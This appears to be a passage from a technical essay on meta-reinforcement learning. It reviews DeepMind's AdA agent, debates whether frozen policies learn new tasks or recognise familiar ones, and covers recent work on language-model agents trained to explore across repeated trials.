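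The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with more trials, and AdA's rose at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. AdA's scores were also higher, but the players reported lag, which may have slowed them down. The team therefore also plotted each group's scores relative to that group's own best. These adjusted scores show how quickly each group improved, but they provide little evidence about which plays better.

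AdA could solve a task that people could not, even when both could see all the rules. The player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off. The team attributes the difference to the difficulty of the controls. People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including Spacer Tool, in which the player must bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching either destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object.

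Learning as fast as humans doesn't show what kind of system AdA is, because the adaptive thermostat corrects its crossed wiring after one step, faster than a person could. AdA is impressive because it reaches human speed on such varied tasks, but it had the equivalent of centuries of practice in XLand before the test, compared with 23 tasks for the people.

### What the adaptation depends on

The team removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time to see which of them mattered.

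| Change | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent memory | Transformer-XL in a network of the same size | Failed to adapt |
| Tasks drawn uniformly at random | Either method of selection | Much lower scores in first and later trials |
| Pool of 200 million training tasks | Pool of 25 billion | Lower scores, with a bigger loss for the larger network |
| Large network without a teacher | Large network with a teacher | Much lower scores, worse than a small network without a teacher |

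Plain recurrent networks were good enough for the bandits and small mazes of 2016, but not for XLand. Giving the recurrent network a store of past activity to look up closed most of its gap with the Transformer-XL. AdA seems to need access to many separate moments, so a summary as short as the bandit player's tally is less likely to capture its memory. The comparison with a thermostat therefore explains much less about AdA than about the bandit player.

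Agents trained on a smaller pool of tasks did worse on new tasks, and the weakest results fell the most. The smaller pool combined 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 sets of goals and rules, while the larger one combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 sets. Even the smaller pool had far too many tasks for a network to memorise an answer to each, but the team suspects that large networks overfit it, learning behaviour that worked on those tasks and not on others. Outer training therefore affects the range of tasks the inner learner can handle, but this finding does not settle whether it learns a new task or recognises a familiar type.

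The kind of variety also matters. In one experiment, the team kept the number of tasks the same but replaced all the landscapes with a single empty room and varied only the objects' starting positions. In the empty room, performance fell as the Transformer grew beyond 42 million parameters, while with varied landscapes it kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size in that experiment. The agents in the two conditions had different teachers, so the landscapes may not account for all of the difference.

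Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size. A student that first copied a teacher and then trained alone overtook an agent that had trained alone from the start, even when the teacher's experience was counted toward the student's total. The team guesses that networks form poor internal representations early in training and have trouble getting rid of them, and that a student with a competent teacher never forms them.

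Each of these comparisons used a single training run per condition, which would be a serious weakness if results varied as much between runs as they did for RL². To measure this variation, the team trained a 76-million-parameter version of AdA from five different starting points. The standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, considerably smaller than the differences between conditions. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the main effects, though the team checked only one of the smaller networks.

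### Larger networks and longer memories

The team trained networks with between 6 million and 265 million Transformer parameters for the same number of steps. Larger networks scored higher, and the gains were greatest when the agent had many trials. To compare gains near the top of the scale, the team plotted $-\log(1-y)$, where $y$ is the score, against the logarithm of network size. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 then counts as much as a rise from 0.9 to 0.95, because both halve the distance to 1. The results lay roughly on straight lines, which were steeper for longer episodes. Extra size therefore improved AdA's adaptation more than its first attempts.

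Longer memory had a similar effect. Scores on the fifth trial kept rising as the team extended the memory's reach beyond 1,800 steps, up to 4,200, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps. The nominal reach relies on information passing up from layer to layer, and the network apparently used directly saved results more easily.

These results support the view that learning within an episode is a separate ability from general skill. If larger networks only played better overall, scores on first and later trials should have risen about equally. But the networks tested differed in size by less than a factor of 100. When the team gave every network the same total amount of computing, the best had about 57 million Transformer parameters, and larger ones did worse because they completed fewer training steps. Much of the large networks' computing went into running them one step at a time,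 which is inefficient. When the team counted only the computing used to update the weights, larger networks still did better.

### Learning from a demonstration

AdA can also learn from actions that it didn't choose. In another experiment, an expert controlled AdA's body for the first trial while AdA's memory recorded the images, actions and rewards. The expert was a version of AdA trained further on the hand-written tasks. AdA then took over for the remaining trials. On the median task, AdA did better with the demonstration than without it, regardless of the number of trials, but worse than the expert.

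A demonstration helped AdA with short walks to a hidden object but not with long ones, probably because the whole demonstration didn't fit into its memory. If the solution used one or two production rules, AdA usually triggered the right ones immediately. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to experimenting. It also got lost when it knocked over objects that the expert had avoided, because the demonstration hadn't covered that situation.

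In one pair of tasks, a yellow cube lies to the right and a black cube to the left, and only the goal differs. AdA did better when the goal involved the black cube, so training had apparently given it a bias towards black cubes or towards the left. After a single demonstration by a person, it went to the yellow cube on the next trial, even though its training had included no demonstrations. An inner learner that can use demonstrations and override a bias in the weights is more flexible than one that only tracks the results of its own choices. This is some of the better evidence that such agents differ in kind from feedback controllers.

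AdA failed Spacer Tool even after its memory had recorded a person's successful solution. The expert version of AdA couldn't solve it either, even after extra training on the hand-written tasks. Spacer Tool calls for using one object to push another, and such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Roli and colleagues would expect this failure, since the robot in their engine-block example also has to find a new use for an object. But the failure doesn't establish their stronger claim that no program could find such a use, because it might reflect how rarely such tasks appeared in training. An agent trained on many more of them might succeed.

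### How long the improvement lasts

Agents trained with at most six trials per episode stopped improving after 13 trials. When the team raised the maximum in training to 24, the agents did considerably better in later trials. The team also lengthened the agents' memory without using more computation. A small recurrent network summarised recent steps, and the Transformer-XL saved only some of the summaries, which extended its memory from 1,800 steps to 7,200. With both changes, AdA kept adapting in episodes of more than 30 minutes, but the longer memory did not help without the longer training episodes.

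AdA evidently combines information from many trials, since it benefits from a longer memory. This counts against the deflationary explanation that it consults only its previous trial, because such an agent would gain nothing from a memory that reached back through twenty.

AdA stopped improving after 13 trials, which gives some support to the view that an agent needs more than adaptation, because outer training determined how long the inner learner kept learning. Duan and colleagues' maze network had the same limitation, although AdA kept improving for about twice its training length. However, DeepMind's team could raise AdA's limit with longer training, so the limit may be only a practical one.

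More recently, researchers have looked for memories that stay the same size and still work on runs longer than those used in training. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained a Transformer that keeps up to 32 recent steps in full and a short summary of everything before them. When the store of recent steps is full, the network combines them with the old summary to write a new one, then clears the store. In one test, an agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door. After training on runs of 500 steps, the frozen network maintained its performance for 4,000 steps, while networks whose memories grew with the length of the run got worse.

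This differs from AdA's achievement because the network kept its gains over a long run but didn't necessarily add to them. The tasks are also much simpler than XLand's. But the experiment shows that an inner learner can keep working when it runs for longer than it did in training. It also gives the deflationary view some support, since swapping in a summary from another task made the agent behave as if it were facing that task. The summary held whatever the network had learned, and the fixed weights acted on it.

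### Rebuilding the experiment

Outside researchers have struggled to follow up AdA directly, because DeepMind didn't release XLand and few university groups could afford five weeks on 64 TPU chips. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) therefore rebuilt the system of rules and goals in a flat grid world that runs at millions of steps per second. It has chains of production rules, distractors and dead ends, like XLand 2.0, and comes with ready-made collections of up to three million rule sets. In the paper's experiments, the agent could see neither the rules nor its goal.

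Hiding the goal matters for the third position because the agent has to infer the goal from its rewards. It discovers more of its task than AdA did, but it still can't choose what to value.

Nikulin and colleagues trained an RL² agent with a plain recurrent memory and tested it over 25 trials per task. Its performance was far from the best possible, especially on the harder tasks. On the most varied collection, it still fell short after a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's. The agent had neither a Transformer nor a teacher, so this was not an attempt to reproduce AdA. The result agrees with the AdA team's finding that plain recurrent memory isn't enough for tasks of this kind, and it shows that a huge amount of experience doesn't make up for it. Others have also built on the grid world, including *XLand-100B* (2024), a large dataset for research on in-context reinforcement learning.

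Nikulin and colleagues also tested the agent on types of goal that they had left out of training, which the AdA team did not do. It scored much lower on these than on familiar types, even in the simplest collection. AdA's 1,000 test tasks combined goals and rules in new ways, but they came from the same generator as its training tasks, so they don't measure how AdA would handle a type of goal it had never seen.

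## Does the policy learn a new task or recognise a familiar one?

AdA's test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks, so its improvement could have come from learning something that its weights didn't contain, or from recognising a situation covered in training and doing what it had been trained to do there.

In the discussion under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a commenter called Vaniver called these two possibilities task learning and task location. Vaniver thought that they blur into each other, since a model trained on a range of situations may also handle situations between them. There is also a risk that we will label every ability we understand as task location, just as some people stop calling anything "artificial intelligence" once we know how to do it.

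Vaniver cared about the distinction because of safety. If a system is safe only because it lacks some ability, learning while it runs could give it that ability. Even with a system that only recognises familiar tasks, which might seem safer, we could misjudge how far its trained abilities extend. Shah agreed the question made sense, but he thought Botvinick's results had almost no bearing on it.

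The number of training tasks doesn't settle whether a policy is learning or recognising. Telling two equally likely tasks apart takes one bit of information, which is all the thermostat needs to work out whether its wires are crossed. XLand 2.0 has at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, and telling that many equally likely tasks apart takes about 133 bits. A policy that collected 133 bits from its surroundings and acted on them correctly would be doing much more than a selector with four thermostats, even if its behaviour could be described as only locating a point in a very large space.

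The two accounts differ more clearly about tasks unlike any in training. If the policy only recognises familiar tasks, the only useful information in its memory should be evidence about which training task it faces. On an unfamiliar task, it should settle on the nearest match and then stop improving. If it can learn new tasks, its memory should gradually build up information about the new task itself, and its scores should keep rising from trial to trial.

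### What outer training aims for

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical report from DeepMind, explains why outer training pushes a network towards Bayesian inference although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Its simplest case is prediction without actions. A program picks a coin at random, with every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely, and tosses it several times. Before each toss, the network gives a probability for heads without being told which coin it has. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so confident mistakes are penalised most.

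Suppose the first three tosses are heads, heads, tails. Out of every 60 training sequences, five begin this way on average, and three of those five continue with another head. A network that answers 3/5 will therefore have the lowest average penalty. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After $n$ tosses, $n_H$ of them heads, the probability of another head is

$$\frac{n_H + 1}{n + 2}$$

The network doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule to get there, because the training data have already done the sorting. Coins that often produce heads, heads, tails account for more of the sequences that begin that way. The same holds for any family of tasks $M$. The predictor with the lowest expected penalty is

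$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before step $t$. It averages the predictions that suit each task, weighted by how probable the observations have made that task.

To use the formula for coins, a predictor needs to store only the number of heads and tails so far. Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory units on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled the lattice of counts that the theory predicts, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads.

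The formula is a weighted list of known tasks, so it resembles task location, but how much depends on the list. Suppose the list contains only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and the ideal predictor for this list is given a fair coin. After 100 tosses, in about 92 cases out of 100, it will assign a probability of at least 98 per cent to one of the two biased coins. More tosses won't help, because the fair coin started with a probability of zero and Bayes' rule can never raise it. After the same 100 tosses, the predictor trained on all possible coins will usually give an answer near 0.5.

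Both predictors follow Bayes' rule exactly. The first chooses between two stored answers, while most people would say that the second learns how the coin behaves. A policy can therefore be Bayes-optimal whether it learns a new task or recognises a familiar one.

The theory applies only if the network can represent the best solution, training finds it, and the test task belongs to the family. Ortega and colleagues point out that when inputs are unlike any in training, such as longer sequences, the result depends on how the network happens to generalise. So the theory gives no guarantee for the unfamiliar tasks on which the two accounts disagree.

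For networks that act, Ortega and colleagues describe two training schemes. In one, the network imitates experts who know each training task, but it chooses its own actions during training so that the experts' knowledge doesn't leak into the record it sees. Such a network picks each action with the probability that an expert would, given the evidence so far. Conjecture's formula for RL² describes this scheme, but RL² uses the other one, in which the network trains for reward and the target is the policy with the highest expected return. This target is generally harder to reach, because the network has no expert to copy and must discover the best policy while it trains.

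### Comparing a network's memory with the ideal

Real training might fall well short of this ideal. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using ten families of prediction tasks and four of two-armed bandits, all simple enough that they could calculate the best possible strategy. Episodes lasted 20 steps. For the prediction tasks, they compared the probabilities that the network and the ideal predictor assigned to each observation. For the bandits, they compared total reward, because different policies can be equally good.

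The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal strategies. Ten networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour. In the examples that Mikulik and colleagues plotted, the match also held for 30 steps, although the training episodes lasted only 20.

Two systems can behave alike but compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained player's memory with the ideal player's. They used a definition from computer science, in which one machine simulates another if each memory state of the second can be consistently translated into a state of the first, so that the two then change in step and give the same outputs. For a bandit whose two arms pay out with unrelated probabilities, the ideal player's memory is four numbers, the counts of successes and failures for each arm. They trained a small network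 to translate the trained player's memory into the ideal player's, and another to translate in the opposite direction, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs.

The ideal strategies simulated the networks very well, but the networks were not always accurate in simulating the ideal strategies, probably because the networks store more information than they need. An ideal predictor treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as the same, but a trained network may represent them differently, since training never penalises it for doing so.

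In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could translate even an untrained network's memory with little error, so an accurate translation is weaker evidence than it seems. They suspect that a large recurrent network with random weights reaches a different memory state for every history. If so, a translator can recover the right counts from that state whether or not the network uses them. The match between outputs is better evidence, because an untrained network doesn't use its memory to make good choices.

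These experiments support the deflationary view by its own standard, since four numbers are almost enough to predict what the bandit player does. They are weaker evidence on whether the policy is locating a familiar task or learning a new one. Payout probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the networks can't have stored a separate answer for each bandit. They have to estimate two quantities from results, but they do this only within the family of tasks they trained on. Mikulik and colleagues also warn that in more complex tasks, training may not reach the ideal at all.

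Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, approached task location more directly. They trained an ordinary RL² agent and another agent, RL¹, whose memory they erased after every trial, but they gave RL¹ the task's identity from the second trial on. RL¹ can't learn from its earlier trials, so if the two agents perform alike, RL² needs nothing from its earlier trials beyond the task's identity.

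Alver and Precup used two environments with only two tasks each. In the first, one of two arms always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. Both agents guessed on the first of ten pulls and were right from then on, for an average total reward of 9.5. In the second, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first trial and walked straight to it in the second. Their learning curves were also similar. Alver and Precup conclude that the memory of a recurrent meta-RL agent holds a belief about the current task, and that the same should be true of any other kind of memory.

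Two tasks are limited evidence for that conclusion. When one pull or one walk reveals everything, the agent has only a single bit to remember, and any agent that succeeds must remember it. The result does establish that location is enough in such cases. To extend the test to XLand, researchers would have to tell the second agent all the hidden rules and the layout of the landscape. If it then did no better than an agent that had discovered them for itself, "task identity" would mean everything there was to learn.

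### When it pays not to learn

Outer training doesn't always produce a policy that adapts. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when a fixed response is better, even if the tasks differ and the policy has a memory. In their bandit, one arm always pays 0. The other has an average payout $\mu$ that changes between episodes, drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual payouts scatter around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. The best strategy is to try the uncertain arm $n$ times and then stay with whichever arm looks better for the rest of the $T$ pulls. The best $n$ maximises

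$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mu \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat\mu_n > 0)\big]$$

The first term is the expected loss from exploring, one point per pull. The second is the gain over the remaining pulls, which comes only from episodes in which the estimate $\hat\mu_n$ is positive and the player keeps pulling the uncertain arm.

Suppose that a single pull revealed $\mu$ exactly. With $\sigma_p = 2$, the uncertain arm is better in 31 per cent of episodes, and trying it once raises the expected total reward if the episode has at least four pulls. With $\sigma_p = 0.5$, it is better in only 2 per cent of episodes, and trying it raises the expected total reward only if there are at least 237 pulls, so a policy for shorter episodes should ignore the arm.

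Noise can have the same effect even when the tasks differ a lot. If $\sigma_p$ stays at 2 but individual payouts vary with a standard deviation of 20, a useful estimate takes more than 30 pulls, and exploring doesn't raise the expected total payout in episodes shorter than about 430 pulls. A player who already knew $\mu$ would gain a lot in an episode of 100 pulls, but no player could learn it quickly enough to benefit. Lange and Sprekeler suggest that evolution should likewise hard-wire behaviour that would take an animal too long to learn, as well as behaviour that works everywhere.

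They then trained RL² networks across a range of values for both spreads and found the same two regimes. Some networks explored and then chose, while others always pulled the safe arm, even when the other arm was better. The boundary between the regimes moved with the length of the episode, as the theory predicted. In networks that learnt, the hidden state settled into one of two patterns depending on which arm was better, while in networks that didn't learn, it settled into the same pattern either way.

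Near the boundary, whether a network explored depended on its random starting conditions. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in those conditions, on a family of tasks where learning was slightly the better strategy. Some explored, while others never tried the uncertain arm. So two networks with the same design, training tasks and algorithm can end up with different kinds of policy, one adaptive and the other fixed. The fixed policy is simpler than a thermostat because its output never changes, even though the network has memory and receives reward as an input.

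### From memorising to learning

The number of training tasks also matters. Kirsch and colleagues (2022) studied its effect on Transformers, using image classification instead of reinforcement learning. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), they created up to 2²⁴ tasks (almost 17 million) from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the images with a random transformation and shuffled the ten labels, so a 3 might be labelled 7 in one task, then look different and have another label in the next. The network saw a sequence of labelled examples and had to label the next image.

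With few training tasks, the networks memorised the answers. With more, they used the examples to identify which training task they were facing. With more still, they could learn tasks they had never seen. The transitions between these stages were fairly sudden, and the last stage required a large enough memory, among other things.

This progression makes sense because each stage becomes harder to sustain as tasks multiply. Weights can store the labels for a few scrambled versions of MNIST but not for millions, whereas a single procedure, such as comparing the new image with the labelled ones already seen, works for all of them. Task location and task learning therefore seem to be different results of the same method, and which one occurs can change with the size of the training set. The AdA team found that a bigger pool of tasks improved performance on new ones, which is consistent with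 this, though even their smaller pool was more than ten times as large as the biggest set here.

This finding may not apply to agents, for two reasons. First, a classifier receives the right label after every image, whereas an agent has to choose actions that reveal what it needs to know. Second, the unseen tasks were still scrambled digits with shuffled labels, so a network that learns any of them may fail on a different sort of problem.

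### New instances and new families

The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is hard to interpret, partly because researchers use "unseen" to mean two things. An unseen task may be a new instance of a family the policy trained on, such as a new maze or a new goal position, or it may belong to a new family, which requires something that no training task did. Duan and colleagues' mazes and AdA's 1,000 test tasks were new instances. A robot trained only to push things faces a new family when it has to open a drawer.

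Policies can fail even on new instances from the training distribution. In Alchemy, a benchmark game DeepMind published in 2021, the player dips stones in potions to make them more valuable. The hidden chemistry that determines what each potion does changes from episode to episode. Alver and Precup report that an agent with a memory did about as well as a random policy unless it had help identifying the task during training. They explain that Alchemy is too complex for the agent to form an accurate belief about it. The test chemistries came from the same source as the training ones, so a change in distribution doesn't explain the failure. It shows that outer training can fail to produce an inner learner even when the family of tasks has a structure worth learning.

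Alver and Precup list other failures that they think their account explains. An RL² agent trained to make a simulated four-legged robot run forwards couldn't make it run backwards. Task location predicts this, since no training task required running backwards. RL² also did badly on even the simplest version of Meta-World, the set of robot-arm tasks, and Alver and Precup again say this is because it hadn't trained on the test tasks. By that reasoning, Duan and colleagues' agent should have failed too, since it hadn't trained on its 1,000 test mazes, but it improved in most of them. To predict which unseen tasks a policy will fail at, the account would need some measure of how far a task is from those in training.

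They also attribute poor results with rare rewards to the agent's inability to update its belief when no reward arrives. But an ideal learner gains information from a missing reward. In their own corridor, reaching the left end and finding nothing proves that the goal is on the right. If RL² struggles in such cases, it is more likely because outer training has too few successes to learn from, or because the network falls short of the ideal learner.

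Teaching a policy a more general learning procedure can make it less dependent on its training family. Algorithm Distillation, introduced by DeepMind researchers in 2022, records an ordinary RL algorithm as it improves on many tasks and trains a Transformer to predict the next action in these records. To predict the later actions well, the Transformer has to reproduce the improvement. One test used ten-armed bandits whose good arm was nearly always odd-numbered in training and nearly always even-numbered in testing. Algorithm Distillation handled the reversal better than RL² did. This is understandable, because a policy trained for reward should favour odd arms, while the algorithm that the Transformer copied was not biased towards them. But even-numbered arms were occasionally good in training, so the test changed how common the tasks were without introducing a new family.

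### METTA on unfamiliar robot tasks

Meta-World is a harder test. In its ML10 version, a robot arm trains on ten families of tasks and is tested on five others. In ML45, it trains on 45 families and is again tested on five others. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, report success rates above 50 per cent on these held-out families, up to about 40 percentage points higher than the other methods they tried. They found that METTA had a substantial advantage over RL².

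METTA has an unusual memory. Its main weights stay frozen during the test, but its memory is itself a small neural network whose parameters change at every step:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_m \tfrac{1}{2}\big\| f_m(k_t) - v_t \big\|^2$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two encodings of the latest input, and the small network $f_m$ learns to predict $v_t$ from $k_t$. Outer training determines both encodings and the step size $\eta_t$. The parameters of $f_m$ count as memory in the sense used here, because they change while the policy runs and are reset for each trial. A short summary of each trial carries over to later ones. METTA's designers built a learning algorithm into the network, so there is no need to search for one. However, that algorithm learns to predict the network's inputs, not directly to earn reward.

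Najar and colleagues tested how much this matters by switching off the memory's updates while keeping the summaries of earlier trials. On ML10, switching them off made almost no difference. They explain that the policy is given the goal's position in ML10, so it mainly has to identify the family of task, which is easy. When they hid the goal in a pushing task, the policy without updates did much worse in the first trial and still hadn't caught up after 25.

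This explanation complicates the headline result, because the policy can't recognise a held-out family from training. "Identifying the family" must then mean something like finding the most similar training family. In a plot of METTA's internal representations, the test tasks lie near related training tasks, which fits this reading. A policy that has learnt to grip, push and pull could succeed at many new tasks by treating them as variants of old ones and using those skills to handle the differences, particularly when it can see where the goal is.

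Another comparison suggests that earlier trials help. A version of METTA without the summaries succeeded on only about 30 per cent of the held-out ML10 tasks. But Najar and colleagues trained it separately, so the gap could partly reflect the summaries' effect on outer training. The clearest evidence of task learning would be a single frozen policy whose success on a new family of tasks rises steadily from the first trial to the last.

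They measured exploration more closely in a maze where the only reward is for reaching the goal. The tasks differ in their start and goal positions, so the test tasks are new instances. After 1.5 million steps of training, METTA's policy covered 45 per cent of the maze, against 33 per cent for a Transformer-based method called TrMRL. The overlap between the places visited in consecutive trials was 0.79 for METTA and 1.00 for TrMRL. TrMRL therefore went through exactly the same places every time, without using its memory of earlier failures to search elsewhere.

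The memory design also affected how well the policy generalised. When Najar and colleagues replaced METTA's memory network with other designs, all the replacements mastered the ML10 training families, but a standard recurrent memory did much worse on the held-out families. Success in training is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy can handle an unfamiliar family.

### An experiment that could decide it

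A decisive experiment would need task families whose hidden rules differ in structure. Suppose researchers train a policy in a grid world where the effect of bringing two objects together depends on which objects they are. They then freeze its weights and test it on tasks where the effect depends on the order in which the policy picked up the objects. The policy can see and do everything the new tasks require, but no training rule involved order, and the researchers choose the test tasks so that acting on any of the old rules fails.

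Nikulin and colleagues came close to this with their held-out types of goal, but their low scores are consistent with either slow improvement or none. To distinguish the two, they would need to plot success over many trials and compare it with two controls. One is a copy of the policy whose memory is erased after each trial, which shows how far general skill goes. The other, modelled on RL¹, is given the rule from training that best fits the results so far, which shows the most a policy could achieve by locating a rule it had already seen.

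They should also rearrange the objects between trials, as Harlow did with his monkeys. Otherwise a policy could find a working sequence of moves by chance and repeat it without learning the rule, just as Ashby's homeostat worked without a model of its wiring.

If the policy's success rose well above that of both controls, the deflationary view would need revision. The policy would still follow a fixed law on a larger state, but a belief about which training task is present would no longer adequately summarise that state. Roli and colleagues' claim that programs can't go beyond predefined properties would also look weaker, although their supporters could reply that grid worlds contain few properties. The result wouldn't address whether an agent must set its own goals.

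If the policy did no better than the controls, those who think that learning within an episode makes a policy different in kind from a feedback controller would have to limit their claim to the kinds of change the policy had met in training. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the policy would be an agent in worlds like those it was trained in, but not in others. This result would give little support to critics who demand more than adaptation unless training on a wider range of tasks also failed, because in Kirsch and colleagues' experiment the ability to learn unseen tasks appeared only once there were enough training tasks.

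## Do language-model agents learn by trial and error?

To learn an unfamiliar rule by trial and error, a system has to act to get information and then use it. A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes, such as a command or a move in a game, and adds the result to the model's context. It is hard to judge whether these agents learn by trial and error, because the models were trained on so many accounts of other people's attempts that a well-informed first guess can look like a discovery. The models also tend to continue a text in the way it began, so an agent that reads its own past attempts may just produce similar ones.

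### A transcript as memory

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, describe such an agent in the terms of meta-RL. It draws each action from

$$a_{e,t} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_{e,t})$$

where $h_{e,t}$ is the transcript of all earlier trials and of the current trial $e$ up to step $t$. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed while the transcript grows. This is RL²'s frozen policy with memory, except that the memory is readable text.

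Language-model agents differ most from meta-RL agents in their outer training. Meta-RL trains a policy to maximize reward over a whole series of trials, whereas a language model's weights come mainly from predicting text, and the RL that follows often scores one attempt at a time. The text includes accounts of people experimenting, so the model may have learned what experimenting looks like. But neither text prediction nor RL on single attempts rewards it for gathering information that becomes useful only in a later trial. Lin and colleagues find that even leading models don't reliably use experience in their context to make better decisions.

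The memory also works differently, because a recurrent network's weights determine what goes into its memory, while software written by people, called a harness, determines much of what goes into a language-model agent's. The harness may keep every word, drop the oldest ones, or have the model write a summary and keep only that. Designers can also tell a language model things that RL² had to learn from rewards. For example, Lin and colleagues tell the model that the task stays the same from trial to trial and that it should use what it learned earlier.

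### Paying for information

Suppose an agent can choose between two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown option gives the same reward every time, either 1 (with probability 0.4) or 0, so the agent can learn which by trying it once.

If there is only one trial, the unknown option earns 0.4 on average, so the safe one is better. If there are two, the agent can try the unknown option first, then stay with it if it paid and switch if it didn't. That earns

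$$0.4 \times (1 + 1) + 0.6 \times (0 + 0.5) = 1.1$$

compared with 1.0 for playing safe twice. Over $N$ trials, the explorer earns $0.7N - 0.3$ and the cautious player $0.5N$. Someone who knew the unknown payout from the start would average 0.7 per trial. The explorer therefore loses 0.3 in total, however long the series, while the cautious player loses 0.2 in every trial.

An agent learns to try the unknown option when training adds up rewards across trials and gives later trials enough weight, but learns to avoid it when training counts only one attempt. If the second of two trials counts $\gamma$ times as much as the first, exploring is worth $0.4 + 0.7\gamma$ and playing safe is worth $0.5 + 0.5\gamma$, so exploring is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. With a third trial discounted by $\gamma$ again, the threshold falls to about 0.37.

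### Training across trials

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (ICLR 2026) trains language models with a discount of this kind. Its method, LaMer, gives a model up to three trials at the same task and stops at the first success. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next trial, and both go into its context. Outer training strengthens actions that led to success in the same trial or a later one, with a discount of 0.6 per trial.

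The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with ordinary RL on single trials. They gave it 24 independent attempts at each task and gave LaMer eight series of three, so both methods learned from the same number of attempts. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which the player can see everything. Minesweeper hides its mines, and Webshop is a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three trials.

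| Task | Reflection without training | Best single-trial RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.4 / 9.8 / 12.1 | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 5.5 / 7.2 / 9.8 | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 2.7 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than single-trial RL on the first trial and much better by the second. An agent that gives up reward on the first trial to gather information would show this pattern, and AdA did not show it. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, LaMer did no worse on the first trial. The weaker first trial in the other two games is only suggestive, because a model that was less skilled at first attempts would show it too.

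A series ends at the first success, so the agent retries only tasks it has failed, and copying its first attempt can't explain later gains. On its second trial, LaMer solved about 40 per cent of the Minesweeper boards it had failed, compared with about 6 per cent for single-trial RL.

But varied guessing might explain the gain. LaMer's models produced more diverse sequences of moves than the single-trial models, and a player that varies its moves will win more often in three tries even if it remembers nothing. If all the boards were equally hard, a player without memory that won 44 per cent of first trials would also win 44 per cent of second trials. The boards left after a failure are probably harder than average, so LaMer may well be using its memory, but these success rates can't establish that. Erasing the context between trials would show how much of the gain depends on memory.

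The researchers also tried LaMer on household chores in a text-based world. They trained it on four kinds of chore, including heating objects, and tested it on two others. It succeeded on 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 per cent for single-trial RL, and on 50.2 per cent of tasks with two objects to put away, compared with 36.0 per cent. Cooling an object is much like heating one, so the agent may have been recognising a familiar task. LaMer's training took two to three times as long, because the trials in a series have to run one after another.

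Lin and colleagues tested less familiar tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and rewarded it for the number of successes in three trials. They then tested it on 256 mazes and 256 games of Mastermind, neither of which had appeared in training. In the maze, the agent sees only the squares next to it and has nine moves per trial. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per trial to find a hidden sequence. The researchers didn't ask for written reflections, because they wanted to isolate the effect of training across trials.

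By the third trial, the model trained over several trials solved 55 per cent of the mazes, compared with 45 per cent for the model trained on single trials and 22 per cent for the original model. In Mastermind, the figures were 59, 21 and 27 per cent respectively. Both trained models were trained on the same games, so the gap between them most likely comes from whether training counted the results of later trials.

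Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since both involve inferring a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. For an agent that remembers, three trials of three guesses amount to one game of nine guesses. The model trained on single trials apparently didn't carry its clues across the reset, although it had played Wordle too. The habit that transferred may therefore have been treating old clues as still valid, which is useful but narrower than learning a new game from scratch.

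The maze results suggest that ordinary RL already produces most of the exploration. After a failed first trial, the original model visited an average of 1.64 new squares in the second, compared with 4.11 for the single-trial model and 4.69 for the cross-trial model. In one run, the cross-trial model listed the routes it had taken in two failed trials, chose a different turn and reached the goal. That route wasn't in its transcript, so the model wasn't just replaying an old one.

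Larger models gained most in the third trial, much as larger versions of AdA gained most in long episodes. The 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two games. However, to compare sizes, the researchers used the saved version of each model that did best on the third trial of the test games, which inflates the results.

### When the reward hardly matters

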